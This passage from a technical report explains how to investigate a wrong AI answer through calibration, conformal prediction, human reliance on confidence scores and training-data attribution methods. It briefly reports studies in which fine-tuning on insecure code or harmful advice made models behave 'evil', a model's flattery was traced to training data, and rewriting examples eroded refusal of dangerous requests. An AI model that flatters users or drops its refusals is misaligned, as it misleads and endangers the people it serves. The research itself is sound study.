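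The near-zero cosine is not very surprising, because two arbitrary directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to right angles. The researchers got a more surprising result when they also derived the two directions by comparing average activations for high and low values. The cosine rose as high as +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, though these extremes come from different layers. This suggests asking for the confidence in a separate call, at least for models like these. Adjusting the activations so that stated confidence followed the accuracy probe made calibration four to seven times better.

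### The measurement can decide the winner

Studies disagree about whether token probability or stated confidence is better calibrated. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that the disagreement is partly due to where researchers read the token probability. They tested 20 combinations of five open models and four sets of questions. In each, they kept the model's answers, its stated confidence and the correctness labels fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability.

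The token score's average AUROC was 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. The average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so the same answers went from looking doubtful to looking fairly certain. Counting only changes too large to be noise, the change of prompt changed which signal was better in 8 of the 20 combinations by ECE and in 8 by AUROC. Most of the difference came from the wording of the instruction.

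An investigator who wants the token probability of "60 days" should therefore calculate it from the stored context, not from the customer's question alone.

### How well frontier models state their confidence

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 frontier models of the time 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model gave an answer and a probability that it was right. Guessing at random among the four options with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. One person also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question. These are some of the results:

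| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as accurate as the human tester, but its Brier score was twice as high because it was often confident when wrong. Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their actual chance of being right. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, had the worst score of all.

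Operators usually have to measure calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on many benchmarks, but none reported calibration. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did, and it showed that training on human feedback made calibration worse.

### Supported by the passage, or true?

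With retrieval, there are two things to be confident about. A claim may follow from the retrieved passages and still be false, like "60 days", or be true without any support in them. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give each its own score in a method called FRANQ. They call a claim faithful if the passages entail it, which is the relation called support here. Their formula is

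P(true) = P(supported) · P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) · P(true if unsupported)

A small entailment checker estimates the probability that the passages support a claim. The method also estimates how likely the claim is to be true if it is supported and if it is not. For long answers, it bases the first of these two estimates on the claim's token probability with the passages in the context, and the second on its token probability without them. For short answers, it uses agreement among samples instead. The main version of the method then uses labelled examples to turn each estimate into a calibrated probability. If "60 days" had a 0.98 probability of support, a 0.9 probability of being true if supported and a 0.3 probability if unsupported, the result would be 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.3, or about 0.89.

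Fadeeva and colleagues treat an unsupported claim as coming from the model's memory, although a model can also produce one by misreading a passage. On short questions, the main version of FRANQ detected false answers better than any rival method for all four models tested, but only by 0.002 to 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. Separating supported from unsupported claims mattered more when the researchers had GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of the passages. FRANQ then scored 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the entailment checker alone, because the passages now often supported false answers.

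In that test, the best way to judge a supported claim was by the probability the model gave it without the passages. The previous section used a similar contrast to detect claims from memory. The probability without the passages can expose an altered date for a famous event, because the model has learned the real one. The insurer's filing deadline is a private fact that the model probably never learned, so this method can't be used to check the old policy.

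### When to send a case to a person

Many operators let the system handle cases where its confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to people. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles, and risk is the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and is supposed to lower risk.

In the example with 100 predictions, the system would be wrong in 22% of cases if it handled all of them. With a threshold of 0.9, it would handle 60 cases and get 12 wrong (20%). People would have to decide the other 40 cases to lower the system's error rate by two percentage points. Temperature scaling would not help, because the same 60 cases would still have the highest scores.

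Calibration does help in choosing the threshold. Suppose a wrong automatic decision costs the insurer 20 times as much as a review by a person, and reviewers make no mistakes. Automating a claim with confidence p then has an expected cost of 20(1 − p) reviews. This is less than the cost of one review only if p is above 0.95, so a claim at 0.93 should go to a person. The calculation is valid only if about 93% of the decisions scored 0.93 are correct.

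A threshold that worked on past cases may have done so by luck, especially if someone tried many and kept the best. Shen therefore calculated an upper bound on the true error rate that holds with 95% confidence and allows for the number of thresholds tried. With 200 labelled questions per task, only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and task met a 20% error limit, and none met a 10% limit. One of the three handled 99.8% of the test questions and got 8.1% of those wrong, but 200 labelled questions were too few to guarantee a rate below 10% in advance.

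Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee. Instead of one label, the system gives a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Take n labelled cases that the model did not train on. For each, subtract the probability that the model gave to the right label from 1.
2. Sort the results from smallest to largest and find the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
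3. For a new case, include every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 labelled cases, q is the 90th result. If q is 0.6, the cutoff is 0.4. A claim that scores 0.93 for "late" gets only that label, while one that scores 0.55 for "late" and 0.45 for "on time" gets both and goes to a person. The method works even if the model's scores are badly calibrated, though the sets will then contain more labels than necessary.

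The 90% applies to all claims together. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so all the errors fall on claims with a single label. If 30 of every 100 claims get both labels, up to 10 of the other 70 may be wrong, an error rate of up to 14% among the claims that the insurer automates.

The guarantee also assumes that the new cases and the labelled ones are like random draws from the same pool. Shen's bound depends on a similar assumption.

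### How 0.93 can be right on average and wrong for this customer

Suppose the insurer checks 1,000 past claims that the sorter scored at about 0.93, and finds that 930 were late. The score looks perfectly calibrated. Then someone separates the claims by how the customer filed them (the figures are invented):

| Filed | Claims | Really late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 900 | 873 | 97% |
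| By post | 100 | 57 | 57% |
| All | 1,000 | 930 | 93% |

Perhaps the sorter uses the date the insurer scanned a letter instead of the date it was posted, which is the one that counts. For a claim filed by post, a score of 0.93 then means a 57% probability that the output is correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) for the whole dataset would not reveal this. Conformal prediction sets could also contain the correct answer for well under 90% of postal claims while reaching 90% overall.

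Real models show similar differences between groups of questions. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident about spatial reasoning and exact words, but slightly underconfident about facts it had almost no information about. The better models often gave 25% confidence for answers about such facts, although those answers were correct far more often than that. Pooling the questions lets some of these opposite errors cancel.

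A change in the data can also make a score inaccurate even if it was accurate for everyone before. Suppose the sorter learned from claims under the 60-day limit, and 400 of the 930 late claims had arrived between day 61 and day 90. Under the new 90-day limit those 400 are on time, so only 530 of the 1,000 are late. The sorter would still give all 1,000 claims a score of 0.93, since neither its weights nor the claims have changed.

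Repairs don't necessarily carry over to new data either. In Shen's study, the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 (almost no correction) for science questions but 8.94 for questions about common misconceptions. Ma and colleagues found that a repair fitted on one set of mathematical questions might work on a second set even though a repair fitted on the second set didn't work on the first. After every change in policy, model or customers, an operator therefore needs enough new labelled cases to check each important group. A claim's distance from the training examples can give a warning before anyone knows the right label.

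### Whether showing confidence improves people's decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early test in which 72 participants predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own prediction and the model's. Participants who saw well-calibrated confidence scores relied on the model more when its confidence was above 80%, but their final predictions were no more accurate than those of participants who saw no scores.

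The researchers suggest that the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and people were no more accurate than the model even where its confidence was low. Knowing when to doubt the model is of little use to people who can't give a better answer themselves. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) gives some support to this account. It reanalysed data from four tasks and found that people improved more where the AI's confidence values added more information beyond their own judgments.

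People mostly have to infer a language model's confidence from its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own token-based confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

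Steyvers and colleagues then tested explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure". They simulated a model that words its answers according to its confidence by keeping only the responses where the phrase matched the confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, but their own answers did not. They usually followed the model, and when they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

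People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated system. In Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 participants judged 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its confidence. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant a probable error, 44% of participants failed to learn the reversal. The experiment gave feedback after every judgment, and the AI's scores separated right answers from wrong ones far more sharply than most real scores do. An insurer's staff get much less feedback, because a customer whose claim they wrongly reject may never complain.

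More recent experiments have tried other displays. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting uncertain words made participants agree with the AI more often. Showing a separate uncertainty for each reasoning step reduced their own checking, such as web searches. No display reliably improved their accuracy.

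One problem with confidence scores is that people interpret them differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. In the researchers' experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source labels had small effects on how accurate an answer seemed, but these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

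A displayed score can also affect the reviewer who is supposed to check it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports an experiment in which people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high, whichever explanation they saw. The insurer could at least learn how often the score changes its reviewers' minds by having them record a decision before the score appears, as Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's participants did.

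## Similar and influential training examples

The insurer can look for the reason behind the label "late" in the past claims that the sorter learned from. Software that promises to show "the training data behind a decision" may list any of three things:

- training items that resemble the input
- training items that contain the same words as the output
- training items that changed the model's behaviour

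A training example contributed to the output only if it changed the model's behaviour. A past claim that closely resembles the new one may have barely changed the weights, because the sorter already handled such claims correctly, while a claim unlike any other may have changed them a lot.

### Nearest neighbours inside the model

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the label from that list. To find the training examples nearest to a new claim, a program runs the new claim and every past claim through the sorter and stores the lists. It then ranks the past claims by the distance between their lists and the new claim's, usually the square root of the summed squared differences. Language models produce a list for every token. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth,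 2026) describes one method that uses the last token's list and another that averages the lists over all tokens.

A program can also find similar examples by comparing the raw inputs. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a study in which people saw the three past loan requests closest to a new one, measured after all the features were put on a common scale. Loans with similar features may still have very different representations inside the model. Two cases with identical representations in the model's last layer always get the same score, because the model computes the score only from that representation.

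Suppose the customer filed on day 74, within the 90 days that the current policy allows. A search might return these five past claims (the data are invented):

| Distance | Filed on day | Policy in force | Label in the training data | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 73 | 2026 (90 days) | Late | On time |
| 0.11 | 75 | 2023 (60 days) | Late | Late |
| 0.12 | 72 | 2026 (90 days) | On time | On time |
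| 0.15 | 78 | 2026 (90 days) | Late | On time |
| 0.19 | 70 | 2023 (60 days) | Late | Late |

Four of the five examples are labeled "late", but none of the four is a good reason for the sorter to call the new claim late. Two of the labels are mistakes, perhaps made by staff who kept applying the old limit, and the other two were correct only under the old policy.

Neighbours with mixed labels can mean that the case is a close call, that someone mislabelled some of the data, or that the model lacks a fact that separates the cases. Here, the claims from days 72 and 73 fell under the same policy but got opposite labels, which the 90-day limit can't justify. The neighbours also include claims under both old and new policies, which suggests that the sorter gives little weight to which policy applied, if it receives that information at all.

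The neighbours' distances are informative too. If most claims have five neighbours within 0.25, the ones in the table are close. If the nearest were at 3.0, the training data would contain nothing comparable, and there would be little reason to trust the score of 0.93. A program that always shows the five nearest examples should also print their distances, because it shows five even when none are close.

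Some displays hide these clues. The loan study showed the model's prediction for each neighbour, which would not reveal a wrong label in the training data. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) describes a system that takes neighbours only from the class the model predicted. This system would leave out the on-time claim from day 72, the one neighbour that contradicts the sorter.

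The two mislabelled claims may have affected the sorter's output, but the sorter doesn't just pick the most common label among past claims. To find out whether they had an effect, the insurer would have to correct their labels and retrain the sorter, or estimate the effect of doing so.

### Matching the words of an answer

A program can search a text model's training data for the exact words of an answer. The best-known tool for this is OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, which works on the institute's own OLMo models because their training data is open. The data for the largest of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that a search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

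The search is this fast because it uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that runs from that position to the end. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the index, and a program can find them much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. For each position in the answer, one lookup finds the longest match that starts there. Even if the rest of the answer from that position does not occur in the collection, the lookup finds where it would fall in the sorted order, and one of the two neighboring entries shares the longest opening with it.

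OLMoTrace drops matches that run across a full stop or a line break, or that lie inside a longer match. It then keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, giving priority to long matches with rare words. For each match, it fetches up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more, and ranks them with BM25, a standard score for word overlap.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, and it can help a reader check a fact. For example, when an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the reader could open a web page with the same words and judge how reliable the page was. In another example, the line "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story also appeared in a piece of Hobbit fan fiction.

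However, Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. If a phrase occurs in ten thousand documents, the model would probably have learned it without any one of them, and the tool shows only ten. The model may also have learned a fact from a document that words it differently, which the tool would not find.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match, leaving short fragments that many files share. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top.

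The matches may also lie in parts of an answer that nobody disputes. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. Decisions are short, which probably explains some of the difference. In the insurer's case, a search for "60 days" would return a few random documents from the enormous number that contain the phrase.

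### The influence function

Someone could measure whether a training example affected a model's output by training the model again without that example. Doing this for every example takes far too long, so researchers estimate the result with a formula from statistics called an influence function. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced this formula to modern machine learning.

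Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. The average slope of the loss was zero at the old minimum, and the extra weight tilts it by ε∇L(z, θ). The weights move until the curvature of the loss cancels the tilt:

H · Δθ + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0, so Δθ = −ε · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The effect on the loss at a test case, per unit of extra weight, is then

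I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the training example's loss. It measures how hard the example pulls on each weight. If the model already fits the example well, the pull is weak.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the training data as a whole resists a change in the weights. Its inverse, H⁻¹, is large in directions where there is little resistance.
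- ∇L(z_test, θ) is the gradient of the test case's loss. It measures how much a change in the weights would affect the output under investigation.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the weights downhill, against the gradient.

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing it means setting ε to −1/n.

The smallest useful case is a model with one weight, θ, that always predicts the mean of its training data. If the data are 2, 3, 4 and 11, θ is 5. With the loss ½(z − θ)², the gradient for an example is θ − z and H is 1. For 11 the gradient is −6, so Δθ = −ε · (−6) = 6ε. With ε = −1/4, the formula predicts that removing 11 changes the mean by −1.5, but the actual change is −2, from 5 to 3.

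| Example | Distance from the prediction of 5 | Predicted effect of removal | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 11 | 6 | −1.50 | −2.00 |

The formula falls short by a quarter in every row because it leaves H unchanged, although removing an example also removes its contribution to H. With n examples the shortfall is 1/n, so with a thousand it would be a tenth of a percent. Even with four examples, the formula ranks them correctly by influence. The example nearest to the prediction, 4, has the least influence, and the furthest, 11, has the most.

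The formula can also predict an impossible loss. If the right answer was 3, the loss at the test case is ½(3 − 5)² = 2 and its gradient is 2. The formula predicts that removing 11 changes the loss by 2 × (−1.5) = −3, which would bring it to −1, but a squared error can't be negative. The actual change is −2, which brings the loss to zero. The estimate is wrong because the formula assumes the loss changes linearly from the present weights, while the real loss is curved.

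Koh and Liang found differences between similarity and influence in real data too. They trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten ones from sevens. Many of the training images that made a test image of a seven harder to classify were also sevens, so a search for similar images with the same label could have listed them as support. They also checked the formula on a model trained on 55,000 images of all ten digits. They removed each of the 500 images with the largest estimated influence on one test image in turn, retraining the model each time, and the results closely matched the estimates.

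Different tools can use opposite sign conventions for influence scores, so the sign needs checking before scores are compared. In Koh and Liang's formula, a positive value means that giving the training example more weight would raise the loss on the test case. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that the example supports the prediction, and removing it should lower the model's confidence.

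### From one weight to billions

H has a row and a column for every weight. One layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of H would have about 280 trillion entries. A method called K-FAC replaces that part with two 4,096-by-4,096 tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the error signals sent back through it during training. This works only if the inputs and the error signals are roughly unrelated. The usual version also ignores interactions between layers. EK-FAC, a refinement, corrects the estimated curvature in each direction.

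In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested K-FAC alongside two simpler methods: GradSim, which drops H altogether, and TrackStar, which estimates it from correlations between gradients. They compressed the gradients for all three methods and scored samples of about five million sentences, because the full training set would have taken too much computation.

Some problems would remain even with an exact H. The formula assumes that training reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Language models have a much more irregular loss, and developers rarely train them until it stops falling. The effect of removing one example also depends on chance, since two training runs on the same data can give different models.

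In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start from the disputed output instead of the training examples. They briefly train two copies of the finished model, one to make the output more probable and one to make it less probable, and then check which training examples' losses differ most between the two. The method relies on the hypothesis that influence is roughly mutual, so that training on the output most strongly affects the losses on the examples that shaped it.

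### Do the top-ranked examples contain what the model learned?

Earlier studies of language models' pretraining mostly lacked a known right answer to compare influence scores with. In November 2026 Sindlinger and colleagues created one by removing data. They chose a property, such as correct reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself", not "herself"), and filtered out the training sentences that had it. They trained one model with those sentences and one without. They then kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the other got wrong, since the removed sentences evidently made the difference there. For each question they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property. These are the best results for models trained on about five billion tokens:

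| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions; words like "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% |
| Facts, from a general collection | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

BM25, which only counts words, found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time because the word "himself" identifies them. It matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on the rest.

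Many of the apparent misses were relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun but may still help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top ten examples for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. The low scores for facts are probably too harsh because the researchers counted only sentences with both names as hits, although they had also filtered out many with just one.

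In another respect the test was generous, because it ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the right version of a test sentence than the wrong one. Influence on the right version alone was not enough to find the relevant data for reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore". An investigator who knows the right answer can make the same comparison between each past claim's influence on "late" and its influence on "on time". A high score is then a good reason to read an example, but it doesn't prove that the model learned the disputed fact from it. The models were also small, and the researchers trained each only once.

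Kowal, Paulo and colleagues argue in *Concept Influence* (2026) that tracing influence from a single output favours training examples with similar wording. They instead measure how training examples influence a direction inside the model that represents a whole trait, such as flattery. This method suits a company that wants to know why its model flatters people, but it is less useful for explaining why a model gave one wrong deadline.

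### Different methods name different examples

Also in November 2026, Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods with one another. The methods came from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, and had every method score 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and dataset.

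Methods from the same family agreed moderately well, but those from different families hardly agreed. The correlation between the rankings of gradient and embedding methods was negligible. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was reliably above 75% only within families. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when methods based on shared words were paired with those based on embeddings. Even these figures may overstate the agreement, because the test allows for a reversed scale, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would count as agreeing.

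Word-based methods often picked documents that shared a prompt template. The other families of methods tended to group examples by response type, and sometimes put safety refusals next to statements about a model's knowledge cutoff date.

Because agreement between the methods is low, someone who reports "the most influential documents" from one method might have named quite different ones with another. The study had no ground truth to determine which method is right. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could choose a method to suit their claim. A court or regulator should therefore ask which methods an expert tried, and ideally have the expert commit to them before seeing results.

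### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting the same examples

The formula predicts what happens when an example's weight changes slightly. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether larger changes have the predicted effect. They studied abstention, which is declining to answer a question with no known answer. For four open models, they used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples predicted to most encourage abstention ("helpful") or most discourage it ("harmful"). Each group made up 2.5% of the data. They then retrained the models after deleting a group, doubling its weight, or rewriting its responses.

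Deleting and doubling had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went the wrong way, and other weights did no better. Rewriting worked. This is the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the researchers replaced the chosen responses with refusals to answer:

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
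| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

In a second experiment, on refusing dangerous requests, deleting examples had little effect. OLMo2-7B initially scored 0.841 on one safety benchmark. Deleting the examples that supposedly taught it to refuse lowered the score to 0.825, but deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806. Rewriting the first set to encourage compliance lowered the score to 0.416, while rewriting random examples the same way lowered it to 0.631.

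The scores pick out examples that matter for the behaviour, since rewriting them had more effect than rewriting random ones. But they are poor evidence that the model would have behaved differently without these examples, which is the claim people most want to make. Rewriting the examples can't establish that claim either, because the model then learns from the new text. Similarly, deleting a cited passage can give a different result from altering it.

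Deletion worked better for Kowal and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially lowered the models' "evil" ratings from a judge model. Deletion may have worked better because the bad examples introduced the behaviour, whereas the examples that teach a model to abstain are scattered throughout ordinary fine-tuning data.

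The insurer could correct the two wrong labels, which is a form of rewriting, or delete the two claims. If it retrains the sorter each way, it may find that only correcting the labels changes the decision.

### Following the training run step by step

Trajectory-based methods estimate how leaving an example out of one training step would have changed the weights, then carry that change forward through every later step. They do not assume that training reached a minimum. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) compared such estimates with actual retraining.

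The biggest mismatch between the formulas and real training was the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Existing methods assumed plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which also averages past gradients and scales each weight's step separately. When Deng and colleagues adapted the method to AdamW, the rank correlation with retraining rose from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B, at the lowest learning rates tested. (The learning rate sets how large each step is.)

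The estimates were much worse at higher learning rates. For Llama the correlation was only 0.28 even with the right optimizer, and for a small image classifier it was 0.09, up from 0.015. The error also grows with the number of training steps after the example, so estimates are more reliable for examples seen late in training.

Anyone who presents such a score as evidence should therefore report the optimizer, the learning rate and when the model saw the example. Only the organisation that trained the model is likely to have these records. The retraining in these tests also left an example out of just one step, so it provides little evidence about the influence of an example that the model saw many times.

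### What an investigator can't get

The insurer can search the sorter's training data, which consists of the insurer's own past claims, but not the assistant's, because companies often keep the training data of their language models private. Liu and colleagues say their tool would work for any language model, but only if the provider has access to the full training data. An outsider depends on the provider to run the search and report the result.

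Influence functions are also slow to compute. Kowal and colleagues found that they took 1,161 seconds for 1,000 training examples, while comparing each example's internal state with a direction for the trait took 57 seconds. At the slower rate, a million examples would take 13 days, and the 3.2 billion documents used to train the largest OLMo model would take more than a century, though many machines could share the work. A fast method can be used to shortlist examples for a slower one, but because the families of methods agree so little, it may discard the examples that the slower one would have ranked highest.

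Training data can also be private or protected by copyright, and tracing tools make it easier to find. The nearest neighbours of a customer's insurance claim are other customers' claims, which may contain medical details. The insurer's investigators may be allowed to read those claims, but the insurer could hardly send them to the customer as an explanation.

Sometimes a model's behavior doesn't depend on a small set of training examples. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern when it recurs in the text. The most influential 10% of training samples accounted for up to half of the total influence on these heads. Removing up to 10% of the samples, chosen by influence, delayed the heads' formation, while removing the same number at random had almost no effect. But the remaining data was enough for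 the heads to form and eventually reach about the same strength. They developed to some extent even when the researchers blocked learning from a random 95% of the samples.

A model's style seems to draw on more training examples than its facts do. Berdoz and colleagues gave a model one extra training step on the examples their method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of a generated text changed. For factual sentences, the top example changed it by 134%, but the top 20 together changed it by only 77%. For literary style, the top example changed it by 98% and the top 20 by 471%. One document may therefore reasonably explain a fact, but a model's tone probably comes from thousands. For facts, the best match by BM25 changed the probability by 159%, more than the top example from their own method.

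### Whether examples help people notice errors

A reviewer at the insurer who sees the five neighbours may still have to decide whether the label is right. Research has given conflicting results on whether such examples help.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared examples with explanations that highlight important features of the input. When the AI was wrong, highlighting made people less accurate than they were without any AI, but examples did not. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also found that people recognised wrong predictions better with examples than with highlighted features.

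But the 2024 study also warns that good examples can mislead people. In one experiment it cites, an AI's wrong recommendation misled experts more easily when it came with correct examples. In another, highlighting helped people reject wrong predictions but examples did not. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, reports that examples often made people rely more on an AI even when it was wrong.

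Some of the conflict may come from which examples people see. Ford and Keane showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they presumably couldn't read, and asked whether a model had classified each one correctly. Half the classifications were wrong. They saw each digit with three training images from the class the model predicted. One group saw the nearest neighbours, and the other saw images chosen to look typical of the class.

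People who saw typical images rated wrong classifications 2.49 on average on a five-point scale of correctness, compared with 2.83 for those who saw nearest neighbours. The two groups rated correct classifications almost the same (4.33 and 4.35). When a model mistakes one digit for another, the nearest images in the wrong class resemble the input, so they make the mistake look reasonable. A typical image of that class makes the mismatch easier to see. The study had no group without examples, so it can't show whether nearest neighbours are better than no examples.

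Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical highlighting system showed that an explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful, and a real experiment suggests the same. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with an AI's help. Their decisions improved when they were shown two nearest-neighbour examples, when the words that mattered to the model were highlighted, and also when random words were highlighted.

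## Finding the cause of a wrong output

The insurer now has a trace of the assistant's run, a set of replays and a list of past claims that resemble the customer's. To decide what to repair, an investigator has to combine this evidence and debug by elimination. The investigator lists the points where the right answer could have been lost and tests them one at a time, so that each result rules out some possible causes.

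A cause here means anything that, if different, would have led to the right answer, and a wrong output usually has several. Suppose a system gave an outdated answer because the old policy was still in the document store, the search ranked the new one too low, and neither passage carried its dates. Changing any one of these might have prevented the error, so the investigator also has to ask which change would prevent the most errors of the same kind without creating new ones.

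### The order of the checks

The checks follow the path of the information through the system, and the slowest and least certain ones come last.

| Question | Evidence | Fault it isolates | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the stored context give the same answer again? | Repeated replays | An unlucky draw, or a fault in the servers | Change the sampling settings, or fix the servers |
| Did the right document exist in the store that day? | A dated inventory of the store | A missing document | Add it |
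| Did the index contain it? | The index version in the trace | Failed or late indexing | Rebuild the index |
| Did the search find it? | The candidate passages and their scores | A poor query, or badly cut passages | Change the query or the cutting |
| Did it reach the context? | The full stored context | A cutoff or length limit | Change the selection of passages |
| Did the answer follow the context? | A substitution test | An answer from memory, or a misreading | Change the instructions or the model |
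| Did the fault begin with a change to the system? | Version records, and replays on the old version | A new model, prompt, setting or piece of code | Undo the change |
| Does the training data account for what remains? | Similar and influential examples, and retraining | Wrong or outdated examples | Correct them and retrain |

Before starting, the investigator copies the trace, the document store and the index, because the first attempted repair will destroy some of the evidence.

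In the insurer's case, 38 of 40 replays gave "60 days" again, so the answer was not a rare result of random sampling, and a server fault isn't needed to explain it. The trace lists the current policy in fourth place, just below the cutoff, so the document was in the index and the search found it. The substitution test showed that the answer followed passage 2. The fault therefore lies in how the system chose its passages.

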